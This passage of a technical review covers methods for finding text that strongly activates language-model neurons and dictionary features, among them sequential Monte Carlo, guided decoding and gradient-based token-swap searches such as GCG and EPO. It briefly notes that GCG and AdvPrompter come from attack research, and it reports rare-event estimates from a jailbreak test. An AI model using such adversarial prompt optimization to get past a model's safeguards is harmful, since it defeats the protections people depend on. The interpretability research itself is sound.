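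The generator also has to propose the right token. If "for" has a probability of 0.02, it appears at least once among 32 sampled extensions of a prompt 48% of the time, compared with 0.3% of the time if its probability is 0.0001.

One attempt at guided decoding seems to have run into this difficulty. *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature* briefly reports that AdvPrompter, another method from research on attacking chatbots, did not work for maximizing arbitrary features. In working notes on the project, Daniel Tan explains that AdvPrompter decodes from a model trained to predict the target sequences, so each token it needs is already likely. An ordinary language model may not assign high probability to the tokens that lead to a feature's trigger. The notes are informal and the post gives no numbers, so this is only weak evidence against guided decoding, but FUDGE would have a similar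 problem with triggers outside its 200 candidates.

### Why appending can end in repetition

Cardoso and colleagues describe the search drifting towards "foo foo foo" for a feature that fires only on "foo". This happens because the search scores only the last token. Suppose the beam contains "we met foo". Adding "yesterday" drops the score to zero, while adding another "foo" keeps it high, so the search keeps the repeated "foo". The same thing happens at the next step. Language models are also prone to repetition, so each "foo" can make the next one more likely to be sampled.

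Yang and Klein measured a similar failure. One of their baselines added a fixed bonus to the score of every word on the topic list, without considering what text might follow. In a trial on fantasy words, raising the bonus from 4 to 8 cut the distinct 1-gram score from 0.33 to 0.04. Perplexity fell from 34.7 to 14.5, so the passages became more predictable as they filled with the listed words. FUDGE's distinct 1-gram score stayed between 0.35 and 0.38 at every strength tested in the same trial. A bonus of 4 had looked safe for the baseline in that trial, but it still often produced repetitive text on the seven test topics.

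Scoring the maximum over the whole text removes the pressure to repeat, but a search that only appends cannot improve the words before the first "foo". The beam search in ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues' method, can therefore also insert tokens in the middle of the text. It picks a random position and samples a token from the model's predictions there. Those predictions depend only on the words to the left, so the new token may fit badly with what follows.

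ADAPT also runs several beams that never exchange prompts, so one early success can't dominate the search. It returns the best prompts from any step, so a short prompt with one "foo" can beat a longer one with five. A search that swaps tokens then starts from these prompts.

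## Sequential Monte Carlo: resampling partial texts

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) generates many texts in parallel, periodically dropping unpromising partial texts and copying promising ones. It chooses which to keep at random, favoring those with higher scores, whereas beam search always keeps the highest scorers. As the number of texts grows, the distribution of SMC's output approaches the tilted distribution. Researchers have used SMC to generate programs, molecules and toxic stories, but no published experiment appears to have used SMC, PPLM or FUDGE to find text that activates a neuron or dictionary feature.

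### Particles, weights and resampling

Each unfinished text is a particle. SMC starts with $N$ empty particles of weight 1 and repeats three steps:

1. **Extend.** Sample the next token of each particle from a proposal distribution $q$. The simplest proposal is the language model itself.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each particle's weight by a factor that depends on the new token.
3. **Resample.** If the weights have become too uneven, draw $N$ particles with replacement, each with a chance proportional to its weight. Then give all the draws the same weight.

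The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $N$ when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) suggests resampling when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as $N/3$.

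To activate a feature, let $M_t$ be the highest activation among the first $t$ tokens, with $M_0 = 0$. The weight update is

$$w_t = w_{t-1} \cdot \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \cdot e^{\beta (M_t - M_{t-1})}$$

The fraction corrects for any difference between the proposal and the language model, and equals 1 when they are the same. Over a whole text, the intermediate maxima cancel:

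$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} e^{\beta (M_t - M_{t-1})} = e^{\beta (M_n - M_0)} = e^{\beta f_{\max}(x)}$$

This is the factor by which the tilted distribution reweights the text. On average, resampling preserves this reweighting, because a particle with three times the weight of another gets three times as many copies. The running maximum also suits SMC because it never falls, so a particle keeps the weight it has gained.

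If the generator is the subject model, one forward pass gives both the next-token probabilities and the activation, so a run takes about as much compute as best-of-n with the same number of texts. Because SMC does not alter hidden states, running the model again on the finished text alone should give the same activation, unless the generator had a prompt or retokenizing changes the tokens.

The correction for the proposal matters when the proposal accounts only for the next token. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked for continuations of "The Fed says" without any word longer than five letters. Blocking forbidden tokens led to "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", where "mortg" has five letters but any natural ending would exceed the limit. Their method, SMC steering, reduces a particle's weight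 when few of its likely next tokens are allowed, so resampling tends to replace it with one that can continue more naturally within the limit.

### Four particles over three tokens

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on "For", 5 on "example" after "For", and 0 on all other tokens. The language model is the proposal, $\beta$ is 1, and resampling takes place whenever the effective sample size is below 2. One possible run is:

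| Token | Texts after extending | Running maximum | Weight factor | Effective sample size | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain / The / For / We | 0 / 0 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 7.39 / 1 | 1.87 | The, and three copies of For |
| 2 | The rain / For years / For the / For example | 0 / 2 / 2 / 5 | 1 / 1 / 1 / 20.09 | 1.31 | For years, and three copies of For example |
| 3 | For years we / For example a / For example the / For example if | 2 / 5 / 5 / 5 | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 | 4 | All four |

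After the first token, "For" has a weight of 7.39 out of a total of 10.39, or 71%, so four draws select it 2.8 times on average. In this run, they select it three times. At the second token, "For example" gets a factor of $e^{5-2} = 20.09$, because the first factor already accounted for an activation of 2. The product of the two factors is $e^5 = 148.4$.

The final texts have an average activation of 4.25. Without resampling, only one of the four would have begun with "For".

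### Before the first activation

Until the feature fires in some particle, every running maximum is 0 and every weight factor is 1, so the weights give no basis for resampling and SMC amounts to independent sampling. For the feature that fires on 1 token in 100,000, a run of 100 particles with 32 tokens each has about a 3% chance of containing any activation, if hits are scattered independently. The other runs return 100 ordinary samples. When the feature fires, SMC copies a text that already contains the trigger, which helps only if later tokens can activate the feature more strongly.

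Statisticians know this weakness from other problems. *Efficient Inference for Coupled Hidden Markov Models in Continuous Time* (2025) reports that standard SMC performs poorly when informative observations are sparse, because the weights stay equal between them.

SMC works better when unfinished texts already show progress toward the target. For Python programming, Loula and colleagues ran the finished lines of each partial program and checked for errors. With ten particles, accuracy was 0.41 with resampling and 0.35 when the same weights were applied only at the end. Resampling also raised a drug-likeness score from 0.40 to 0.58 on a molecule-writing task, but it made no difference on database queries. On maths problems, *Rollout Roulette* (2025) reports that particle methods scaled 4 to 16 times faster than earlier search methods. Resampling may also help with a feature whose activation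 builds up over a phrase, but a feature that fires on a single rare word gives no early signal to guide it.

One remedy is to score unfinished texts by something other than the activation. Let $\psi_t$ be any positive score for the first $t$ tokens. Each weight factor before the last becomes $\psi_t / \psi_{t-1}$, and the last becomes $e^{\beta f(x)} / \psi_{n-1}$. The intermediate scores cancel when the factors are multiplied, as *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) points out for its own scores, so they affect how efficient the search is but not its target distribution.

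An obvious choice is $\psi_t = e^{\gamma U_t}$, where $U_t$ is the running maximum of the feature's value before the cut-off and $\gamma$ sets how much that maximum matters. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a text that has reached $-1$ gets 12 times the weight of one that has reached $-6$. However, a rise in $U_t$ may come from another feature with an overlapping direction, and then SMC fills its population with the wrong texts. The last factor corrects the weights of those texts, but it cannot restore the texts that SMC dropped to make room for them.

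A better proposal can also produce the first activation. Lew and colleagues suggest proposing tokens from a language model whose prompt describes the task, and using SMC to correct its mistakes. For a feature, the prompt could contain activating passages, since prompted writers activate most features at high rates. The ratio $p/q$ would then correct for the prompt, provided both models use the same tokens. But these ratios also multiply across tokens. If the prompt raises the probability of a typical token by 50%, the weight of a 32-token text is divided by about 430,000. The few texts that the prompt affected least would then get most of the weight.

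### The optimal lookahead function

The ideal score for an unfinished text follows from the tilted distribution. To find how often a text from that distribution begins with $x_{\le t}$, we add up the probabilities of all its possible endings:

$$\pi_\beta(x_{\le t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x_{>t}} p(x)\, e^{\beta f(x)} = \frac{p(x_{\le t})}{Z}\; \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\beta f(x)} \mid x_{\le t}\right]$$

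SMC will have the right mix of openings at every step if it weights each one by the last factor. The optimal lookahead function is therefore the average exponentiated score of the finished text, given its opening:

$$\psi_t^*(x_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{\beta f(x)} \mid x_{\le t}\right] = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{\le t})\; \psi_{t+1}^*(x_{\le t}, v)$$

The second form says that the value of an opening is the average value of its one-token extensions $v$.

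In the earlier example, the feature fires with probability 0.6 after "for" and 0.01 after "the" or "rain", and its activation is 8 when it fires. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal value is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 2981 = 1789$ after "for" and 30.8 after either of the other tokens. The probability of sampling "for" from the language model is 0.02, so the average value before the token is sampled is 66. Sampling "for" multiplies the weight by 27, and sampling either of the other tokens multiplies it by 0.47. SMC can therefore favour "for" before the feature has fired.

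We can also use the lookahead function in the proposal, by making $q$ proportional to $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, \psi_t(x_{\le t})$. FUDGE uses the same idea without resampling. With the optimal function, the weight factors are constant and each particle is an exact sample from the tilted distribution, so resampling is unnecessary. If the function is imperfect, the weights and resampling correct part of the error.

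Before the first token, the optimal lookahead function's value is $Z$ itself, so computing that function is no easier than computing $Z$. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes this point about rare events, where computing the ideal score includes estimating the event's probability. In practice, the lookahead function has to be an approximation.

### Learning the lookahead function

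Zhao and colleagues call the lookahead function a twist, and SMC that uses one twisted SMC. They train a neural network $\psi_\theta$ by comparing two sets of openings. The gradient for texts cut after $t$ tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log \psi_\theta(x_{\le t})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log \psi_\theta(x_{\le t})\right]$$

The first term raises the network's score for openings of texts from the target distribution. The second lowers it for openings that are common under $\pi_\theta$, the language model reweighted by the current network. Training stops changing the network once the two distributions of openings match. Rejection sampling can supply exact samples from the target distribution if it is fast enough. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues generate a batch of texts and weight them by their true final scores.

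One experiment sampled stories from a language model with 33 million parameters, targeting those that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Drawing an exact sample could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and weighting ordinary samples generally found no qualifying story. Resampling with the learned lookahead function worked when the run had enough particles. Putting the function into the proposal worked with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then neither helped nor hurt. Most of the gain therefore came from the lookahead function.

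The next table compares single texts sampled with a learned lookahead function, without resampling, to texts from generators trained by reinforcement learning with PPO or DPG. It lists the KL divergence, in nats, from the target distribution to each method's output distribution. This divergence is large if the method misses texts that the target distribution contains.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
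|---|---|---|---|
| Lookahead, contrastive training | 1.07 | 0.47 | 8.87 |
| Lookahead, FUDGE training | 2.00 | 0.77 | 19.85 |
| Trained generator, PPO | 1.32 | 0.87 | 14.07 |
| Trained generator, DPG | 1.12 | 0.57 | 4.90 |

Contrastive training did best on toxic stories and reviews. In the opposite direction, which penalizes writing texts outside the target distribution, PPO did slightly better on toxic stories, at 0.98 against 1.11. For infilling, the methods wrote 15 tokens to fit before a given 10-token continuation. A single lookahead network took the continuation as input and handled 2,000 different ones. Its errors were larger on this task, perhaps because it had to handle so many continuations, though infilling may simply be harder. A single network for a whole dictionary of features would face a similar task and might have the same problem.

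Rare targets leave few positive examples to learn from, as with FUDGE. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, studied this problem with the same story model and a target so toxic that rejection sampling accepted only 0.06% of stories. They trained the language model on its own SMC output, trained a new lookahead function for the changed model, and repeated the cycle. To keep the target the same, they included the ratio of the original model's probability to the new model's in the weights. The divergence fell from 7.97 to 7.03 nats in the first round but only to 7.02 in the second.

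SMC evaluates the network at every token, which also limits how large the network can be. Kim and colleagues used a small one for this reason. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes a choice between a function with limited capacity and a second forward pass per token.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, worked out how accurate the function must be. They define $1 + \varepsilon$ as the largest ratio, over all openings, between the function's value for an opening and its average value one step later. Without a useful bound on $\varepsilon$, the computation needed for accurate sampling grows exponentially with the text length $n$, measured in tokens, in the worst case. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, the computation grows only polynomially.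 The number of particles they show to be sufficient includes the factor $(1+\varepsilon)^{6(n-1)}$, which for 32 tokens is about 6 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 50 million at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The bound on the number of particles also contains the sixth power of the largest change that one token can make to the lookahead value. In the "for" example, that change is a factor of 27, whose sixth power is about 390 million. The bound is therefore large for features with sudden triggers, though real runs may need far fewer particles. Zhu and Lu also prove that guiding one text at a time, as FUDGE does, cannot by itself reach arbitrary accuracy unless the lookahead function is exact, whereas SMC can approach the target by adding particles.

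### Estimating how common activating text is

SMC also estimates $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta f(x)}$ over texts sampled from the language model. With resampling at every step, the estimate is the product of each step's average weight factor. In the four-particle run, these averages are 2.60, 5.77 and 1, so the estimate is 15.0. Skipping the final resampling doesn't change the estimate, because the weight factors at the last token are all 1. The expected value of the estimate is exactly $Z$ for any number of particles.

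A large $Z$ can mean that activating text is common or that it is rare but very strong. With equal final weights, one can separate the two by undoing the tilt:

$$P(f(x) \ge c) \approx \hat{Z} \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i:\, f(x_i) \ge c} e^{-\beta f(x_i)}$$

Three of the four final texts have an activation of 5, so the estimated probability of reaching 5 is $15.0 \times 0.75 \times e^{-5} = 0.076$. The same formula without a threshold should give 1, but here it gives 0.58 because no inactive text survived. Such a shortfall is a sign that a run had too few particles. A full-size run could estimate how often the language model itself writes text that activates the feature, which corpus search cannot do.

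For rare features, an estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in nearly every run. Suppose the feature that fires on 1 token in 100,000 always has an activation of 8 when it fires. At $\beta = 1$, $Z$ is about 1.95. With 100 particles, about 97% of runs give an estimate of exactly 1, and most of the others give roughly 31. A run that gives 1 shows no sign of having missed the feature, and even the check above gives a perfect 1.

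Zhao and colleagues offer a stronger test. The logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, but it is too high on average if one particle follows an exact sample from the target and always survives resampling. The gap between these two averages shows how far SMC's output could be from the target. If the target includes only texts above a chosen activation, any such text that the language model happens to write is an exact sample.

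*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to SMC on a feature, though its target is toxicity. The method groups unfinished texts by their hidden states and gives every group about the same number of particles. A group with few particles gets more copies, each with a smaller weight, so the group's total weight stays the same. Later in the text, the method groups by toxicity score instead. It needs no training, and its estimate is right on average for any grouping.

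They tested it on a story opening that led to a toxic continuation about once in 81,000 samples, giving each method 14,336 samples per run. The best hidden-state grouping gave an average estimate within 1% of the reference, while twisted SMC was off by 10.5%. Grouping by the toxicity of the unfinished text alone was off by 50%, even though 97% of its final texts were toxic. A high hit rate did not bring an accurate estimate, which is a reason to be wary of relying on the activation of unfinished text. These averages cover 40 runs, and even for the best method the spread between runs was larger than the probability being estimated.

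Grouping by hidden state also did better in a jailbreak test with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples per run. Its errors were 14% to 26% in three categories of harmful request, compared with 54% to 100% for twisted SMC. The same method could target a feature by using its activation in place of the toxicity score. The hidden states would come from forward passes that the generator already has to run.

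Another approach compares whole samples and raises the required score in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this with prompts and responses. It estimates a small probability by multiplying the larger probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. With four stages that each admit one sample in ten, the method can estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 without relying on ordinary sampling to find such a rare case. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies the idea to vectors in activation space. That could estimate how often a feature fires, but the vectors would not show which texts activate it.

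### When all survivors share an ancestor

Every final text in the four-particle run begins with "For", and three begin with "For example". The first resampling kept only two openings, and the second removed the last descendant of "The". Once an opening has no descendants, SMC cannot recover it. With 100 particles and $\beta = 1$, a text with activation 8 has 97% of the total weight if the others have activation 0, so the next resampling replaces nearly the whole population with copies of that text. The copies can continue differently, but they all contain the same trigger in the same context.

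*Simple conditions for convergence of sequential Monte Carlo genealogies with applications* (2020) notes that the number of distinct ancestors falls rapidly as the sequence grows. According to *Asymptotic genealogies of interacting particle systems* (2018), the expected number of steps back to the most recent common ancestor grows in proportion to the number of particles. Doubling the particles therefore roughly doubles the length of text over which more than one opening can survive.

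Resampling only when the effective sample size is low avoids discarding partial texts unnecessarily. Even when all weights are equal, drawing 100 times with replacement from 100 partial texts keeps only about 63 distinct ones on average. But with too little resampling, the weights become uneven and a few texts dominate the results.

The method of drawing survivors also affects how much ancestry is lost. Systematic resampling lays the particles' weights end to end and picks particles at evenly spaced points from a random start. If all weights are equal, every particle survives exactly once, and *Path storage in the particle filter* (2013) notes that this can remove the loss of ancestry entirely. In SMC steering, Lew and colleagues extend each particle in several ways, choose $N$ survivors from the extended particles without replacement, and adjust the weights so that the estimate of $Z$ stays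 correct on average. This prevents the same extended particle from being chosen twice, but different survivors can still share an opening.

*Sampling for Quality* (2026) describes revising texts after resampling. The algorithm proposes a change to a particle and accepts or rejects it by a rule that preserves the target distribution. Changes that reach back far enough can replace the shared opening. A simpler remedy is to use several independent runs, since ten runs of ten particles have at least ten separate ancestors. Combining them correctly requires weighting each run by its estimate of $Z$, so a run that has found a much stronger activation than the others again gets most of the weight.

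These remedies address losses of diversity that the sampler causes, but diversity also depends on the target distribution. When Kim and colleagues used rejection sampling to draw exact samples from their strongly toxic target, the stories were slightly less alike than ordinary ones, with an average similarity of 0.40 compared with 0.46. Stories can be toxic in many ways, but if a feature responds to only one phrase, even exact samples will differ mainly in the text around that phrase.

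## Searching by swapping tokens

Token-swap search starts from a complete text, often random tokens, and can replace any token at any step. Sequential Monte Carlo generates text from left to right, so it cannot easily revise the opening. Among the methods guided by the activation, token-swap search has the most published tests on neurons, dictionary features and other directions, so it is the natural benchmark for PPLM, FUDGE or sequential Monte Carlo on a feature.

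### Estimating every swap at once

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token text allows about 600,000 single-token swaps. Running the subject model on every one would be far too slow, so most token-swap searches first estimate the swaps' effects from a single gradient. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to find small edits that fool text classifiers. In one case, changing the last letter of "mood" to "P" changed a classifier's label for a news story from World to Sci/Tech.

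A model normally looks up each token's embedding in a table, and a lookup has no gradient. But the lookup gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. That multiplication does have a gradient. A backward pass therefore gives the derivative of the activation score $f$ with respect to every entry of the one-hot vector, including the zeros:

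$$G_{i,v} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,v}} = E_v \cdot \nabla_{z_i} f$$

Here $e_{i,v}$ is the entry for token $v$ at position $i$, $z_i$ is the embedding at that position, and $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the estimated change in activation is

$$\Delta f \approx G_{i,b} - G_{i,a}$$

One forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all 600,000 swaps. However, as in the BERT searches, the estimate can be badly wrong for a token whose embedding is far from the current token's. Suppose a prompt ends in "lunch", whose entry is 0.3, and the entries for "example" and "oven" are 2.1 and 2.4. The estimated gains from replacing "lunch" are then 1.8 for "example" and 2.1 for "oven". Running the model on both new prompts might show that "example" raises the activation by 5 and "oven"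 lowers it by 0.5.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method from 2023, therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist tokens. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, GCG picks positions at random, fills them with random tokens from the best $k$ candidates, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the prompt with the highest measured activation. It then computes a new gradient, because each swap changes the effects of the others.

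### Evolutionary prompt optimization

GCG pays no attention to fluency. Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which looks for prompts at several levels of fluency in the same run. A prompt's score is still its activation minus $\lambda$ times its cross-entropy, but the best $\lambda$ varies from feature to feature, so they did not want to fix it in advance. In their experiments on Pythia-12B, a run went as follows:

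1. Fill eight slots with prompts of 12 random tokens, and give each slot its own $\lambda$. The eight values run from 0.1 to 10, each larger than the last by the same factor.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole score, including the fluency term, and shortlist 512 tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 children of each prompt. Each child differs from its parent at one random position, where it has a random token from the shortlist.
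4. Run the model on all 256 children. For each slot, keep the child with the highest score at that slot's $\lambda$.
5. Return to step 2. Every 30 iterations, first restart the population by drawing a $\lambda$ at random between 0.667 and 6, keeping only the prompt that scores best at that value.

A run of 300 iterations evaluates 76,800 children. The same child can fill several slots, and results were substantially worse when Thompson and colleagues required a different child for each slot. The search includes restarts because both GCG and EPO often get stuck at prompts that no single swap improves. A restart discards most of the population, but ten iterations later the prompts were typically much better at every level of fluency.

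The search returns a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts for which it found no alternative with both higher activation and lower cross-entropy. For neuron 5 in layer 27, the frontier from one run included the three prompts below. The last three columns give their scores at different weights.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
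| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.27 | 3.37 | 1.93 | −1.10 | **−31.4** |
| wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 3.64 | 2.30 | **−0.98** | −33.7 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 7.35 | **3.85** | −2.76 | −68.9 |

Each weight selects a different prompt. All three end in the fragment "m" after a phrase such as "the best" or "the first". The frontier also contains a variant of the first prompt that ends in a full stop instead of "m", and this variant's activation is only −0.11. The less active prompts on a frontier can therefore serve as controls. Here, the comparison shows that the last token matters.

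Thompson and colleagues also tested more systematically which tokens matter. At each position they tried 32 replacements from the gradient-based shortlist and recorded how far the activation fell. A neuron in layer 2 depended mainly on tokens near the end of the prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier words. This test helps with interpreting optimized prompts, which tend to contain odd tokens that have little to do with the feature.

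### Neurons and random directions in Pythia-12B

In the most thorough test, Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times from different random starts on the "example" neuron, L10.N5 (neuron 5 in layer 10). The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Unrelated prompts can also activate this neuron up to about 5, so a researcher who did one run and got 2.4 would probably learn nothing about its response to examples.

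The strongest prompt ended in "example," but was otherwise mostly gibberish, with an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. The fluent prompt "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" reached 7.34, about 72% of that activation. Its cross-entropy was 3.48, making it slightly more predictable than the average 12-token extract from the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. The 60 runs evaluated about 55 million tokens in total, not counting the backward passes.

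The runs also produced the Spanish word "ejemplo" and another misspelling, "Exsample". But prompts that strongly activate a neuron don't always show what it responds to. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, EPO found prompts with higher activations than the best corpus passage, which reached 4.6. The prompts contained words for components, such as "nodal" and "subsystem", list markers such as "1:", and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what these have in common, and the neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

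They then tested EPO on random directions. They drew 50 random vectors at each of seven layers of the residual stream and searched for text whose normalized activation aligned with each vector. With no limit on fluency, EPO achieved higher alignment than a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the results were broadly similar, with the scan doing slightly better. EPO had more difficulty in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

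Thompson and colleagues illustrate how much more efficient EPO is than random sampling by saying that it takes about a trillion attempts to draw a value 7.5 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution. The actual figure is about 31 trillion, since the probability of exceeding 7.5 standard deviations is $3.2 \times 10^{-14}$. Either number is only an illustration, because they estimated the mean and standard deviation from 1,024 random prompts, which are too few to show whether the distribution stays normal that far out. Sampling from a language model would also be a stronger baseline than drawing every token at random.

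### Dictionary features

The blog post that tried to activate a legalization feature and a Wonder Woman feature together also describes running EPO on single dictionary features. For the legalization feature in GPT-2 Small, the first run produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the feature more strongly than any passage in the 3-million-token corpus. A larger set of tests used Gemma 1 2B with 20-token prompts and 768,000 candidates per feature, ten times as many as Thompson and colleagues used. The resulting prompts mostly resembled the kind of text that each feature seemed to respond to, judging by the corpus passages.

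One feature seemed to respond to statements that something is prohibited, but its optimized prompts were more about meetings, and its interpreters concluded that their first reading was wrong. Another feature responds to repeated tokens, but one of its strongest prompts included the fragment "shenan" without repeating it. The search had probably found a token that scores highly for a reason unrelated to repetition. The Gemma tests also measured features with the direction the SAE uses to rebuild activations and left out the SAE's offset. Their scores are therefore not the features' true activations, and a high score does not prove that the feature fired.

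Graham and colleagues made the comparison more systematic in ContextBench. Its SAE task covers 205 dictionary features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose features that vary in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. The detailed results cover only the 102 Gemma features. For each feature, they started EPO from three random pieces of web text and ran it for 150 iterations on 36-token prompts. They scored each text by its maximum activation and counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

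The table shows how often each method achieved a higher activation than the strongest corpus passages and than GPT-4o, which was given those passages and Neuronpedia's description of the feature.

| Method | Beat corpus passages | Beat GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| EPO with language-model suggestions | 94.9% | 98.7% |
| EPO with inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% |
| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% |
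| GPT-4o | 17.3% | – |

The recorded corpus maxima in this study are unreliable, but the win rates do not depend on them, because dividing two activations by the same number doesn't change which is higher. The fluency limits affect the win rates more. GPT-4o produced text within the limits for only 75 features and GCG for only 80, so win rates involving either method are based on fewer comparisons. Some of GPT-4o's texts may have fallen outside the limits because they were too predictable, which is not much of a drawback in text meant for people to read.

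EPO also found activating text that the evidence given to GPT-4o did not point to. For one feature, the corpus passages suggested a response to recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants got stronger activations by naming famous people from the past. Another feature responds mostly to the number "1", but its description on Neuronpedia was misleading. GPT-4o followed the description and failed, whereas the EPO methods, which did not use it, produced text that activated the feature strongly. The two EPO variants had the greatest advantage on features that respond to a wide range of words.

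### Changing several tokens together

A search that swaps one token at a time has trouble with words that take up two tokens. Suppose a tokenizer splits "oboe" into "ob" and "oe", and "lute" into "l" and "ute". To get from one to the other, the search has to pass through "loe" or "obute". Both are much less fluent than either real word and may not activate the feature, so the search rejects them and stays at "oboe". Thompson and colleagues give this as a reason EPO gets stuck, and suggest adding insertions and deletions.

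Graham and colleagues got around the problem by using other language models. Their first variant, EPO-Assist, gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, every 50 iterations. GPT-4o looks for patterns and writes new examples, including grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts. EPO adds these to its population and continues swapping tokens. Unlike the GPT-4o baseline, this variant uses no corpus passages or feature descriptions, so GPT-4o's only information about the feature comes from the search.

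The second variant, EPO-Inpainting, uses LLaDA, a language model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. Every 15 iterations, it freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations, then freezes each remaining token with 25% probability. LLaDA rewrites the rest, about 56% of the text on average. A rewrite can replace both halves of a word at once while leaving the likely trigger in place. The method assumes the important tokens are the ones where the feature fires, so if a feature fires on "example" only after "for", inpainting may keep "example" and rewrite "for".

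EPO-Assist beat plain EPO on 57% of features and lost on 38%, while EPO-Inpainting won on 60% and lost on 37%. With about 100 features, the 95% confidence intervals for these win rates are roughly 47% to 66% and 50% to 70%. The improvement is therefore modest, with weaker evidence for EPO-Assist, and the two variants are too close to rank.

### A noisy estimate and an unlucky start

Other failures come from the gradient. Cardoso and colleagues replayed earlier GCG searches for 50 dictionary features of Gemma 2 2B. At each step they tried 64 swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates and 64 sampled from the language model's predictions, and recorded which swaps raised the activation.

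Successful swaps came almost equally from every part of the gradient's shortlist, so a token's rank was a poor guide to whether it would help. However, the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The model's own predictions also supplied many successful tokens that the gradient had ranked in the middle or near the bottom. Those near the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting, whose effect the gradient seems to underestimate.

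The shortlist can still be useful despite these results. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the 1,024 with the best estimates are the top 0.4%, and the first result concerns only the order within that group. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, successful swaps were more common among those with good estimates. The gradient can help find a promising group of tokens, but picking only the top few would miss many good ones. This supports EPO's practice of sampling at random from a long shortlist.

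Cardoso and colleagues also tested how much the starting prompt matters. They took the two prompts with the highest and lowest average activation among the six in their main experiment. A language model had written the best one, and the worst consisted of random tokens. They ran GCG three times from each on 50 mostly difficult features, and the model-written prompt gave the better result 62% of the time. But because they chose the two prompts based on their earlier results, the comparison cannot show how much of the advantage comes from starting with real text.

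Runs from the same prompt also reached different activations. The median gap between the best and worst of three such runs was 20% of the feature's corpus maximum. These runs differed only in which swaps GCG tried, so chance affects the result even after a good start. This gap and the spread over 60 runs on the "example" neuron are strong reasons to run a token-swap search several times before concluding that a feature is hard to activate.

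### ADAPT and the other searches

ADAPT, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, addresses both problems. It first runs the beam search described earlier, starting from thousands of single tokens, and then spends 25 iterations improving about ten of the resulting prompts. At each iteration, it chooses at random between a gradient-guided swap, as in GCG, and replacing a token with one sampled from the model's predictions at that position. Sampling can introduce useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low. ADAPT splits the prompts into three groups, each with some places reserved for it, and applies a fluency penalty that grows stronger during the search.

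They compared ADAPT with GCG, EPO and BEAST, the beam search that only appends tokens, on 486 dictionary features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%. GCG did well in early layers but worse in later ones, where BEAST slightly outperformed it. GCG and BEAST also tended to fail on different features, which may explain why combining beam search with swaps gave more consistent results across layers than using either alone.

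In this experiment GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features, while in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency, so GCG's gibberish counted in full, whereas ContextBench excluded most of it. They also reported the best of six independent GCG attempts, which is a considerable advantage because the result depends so much on the starting point. EPO spread its six slots over different fluency weights within one population, and these slots tend to fill up with variations on the same prompt.

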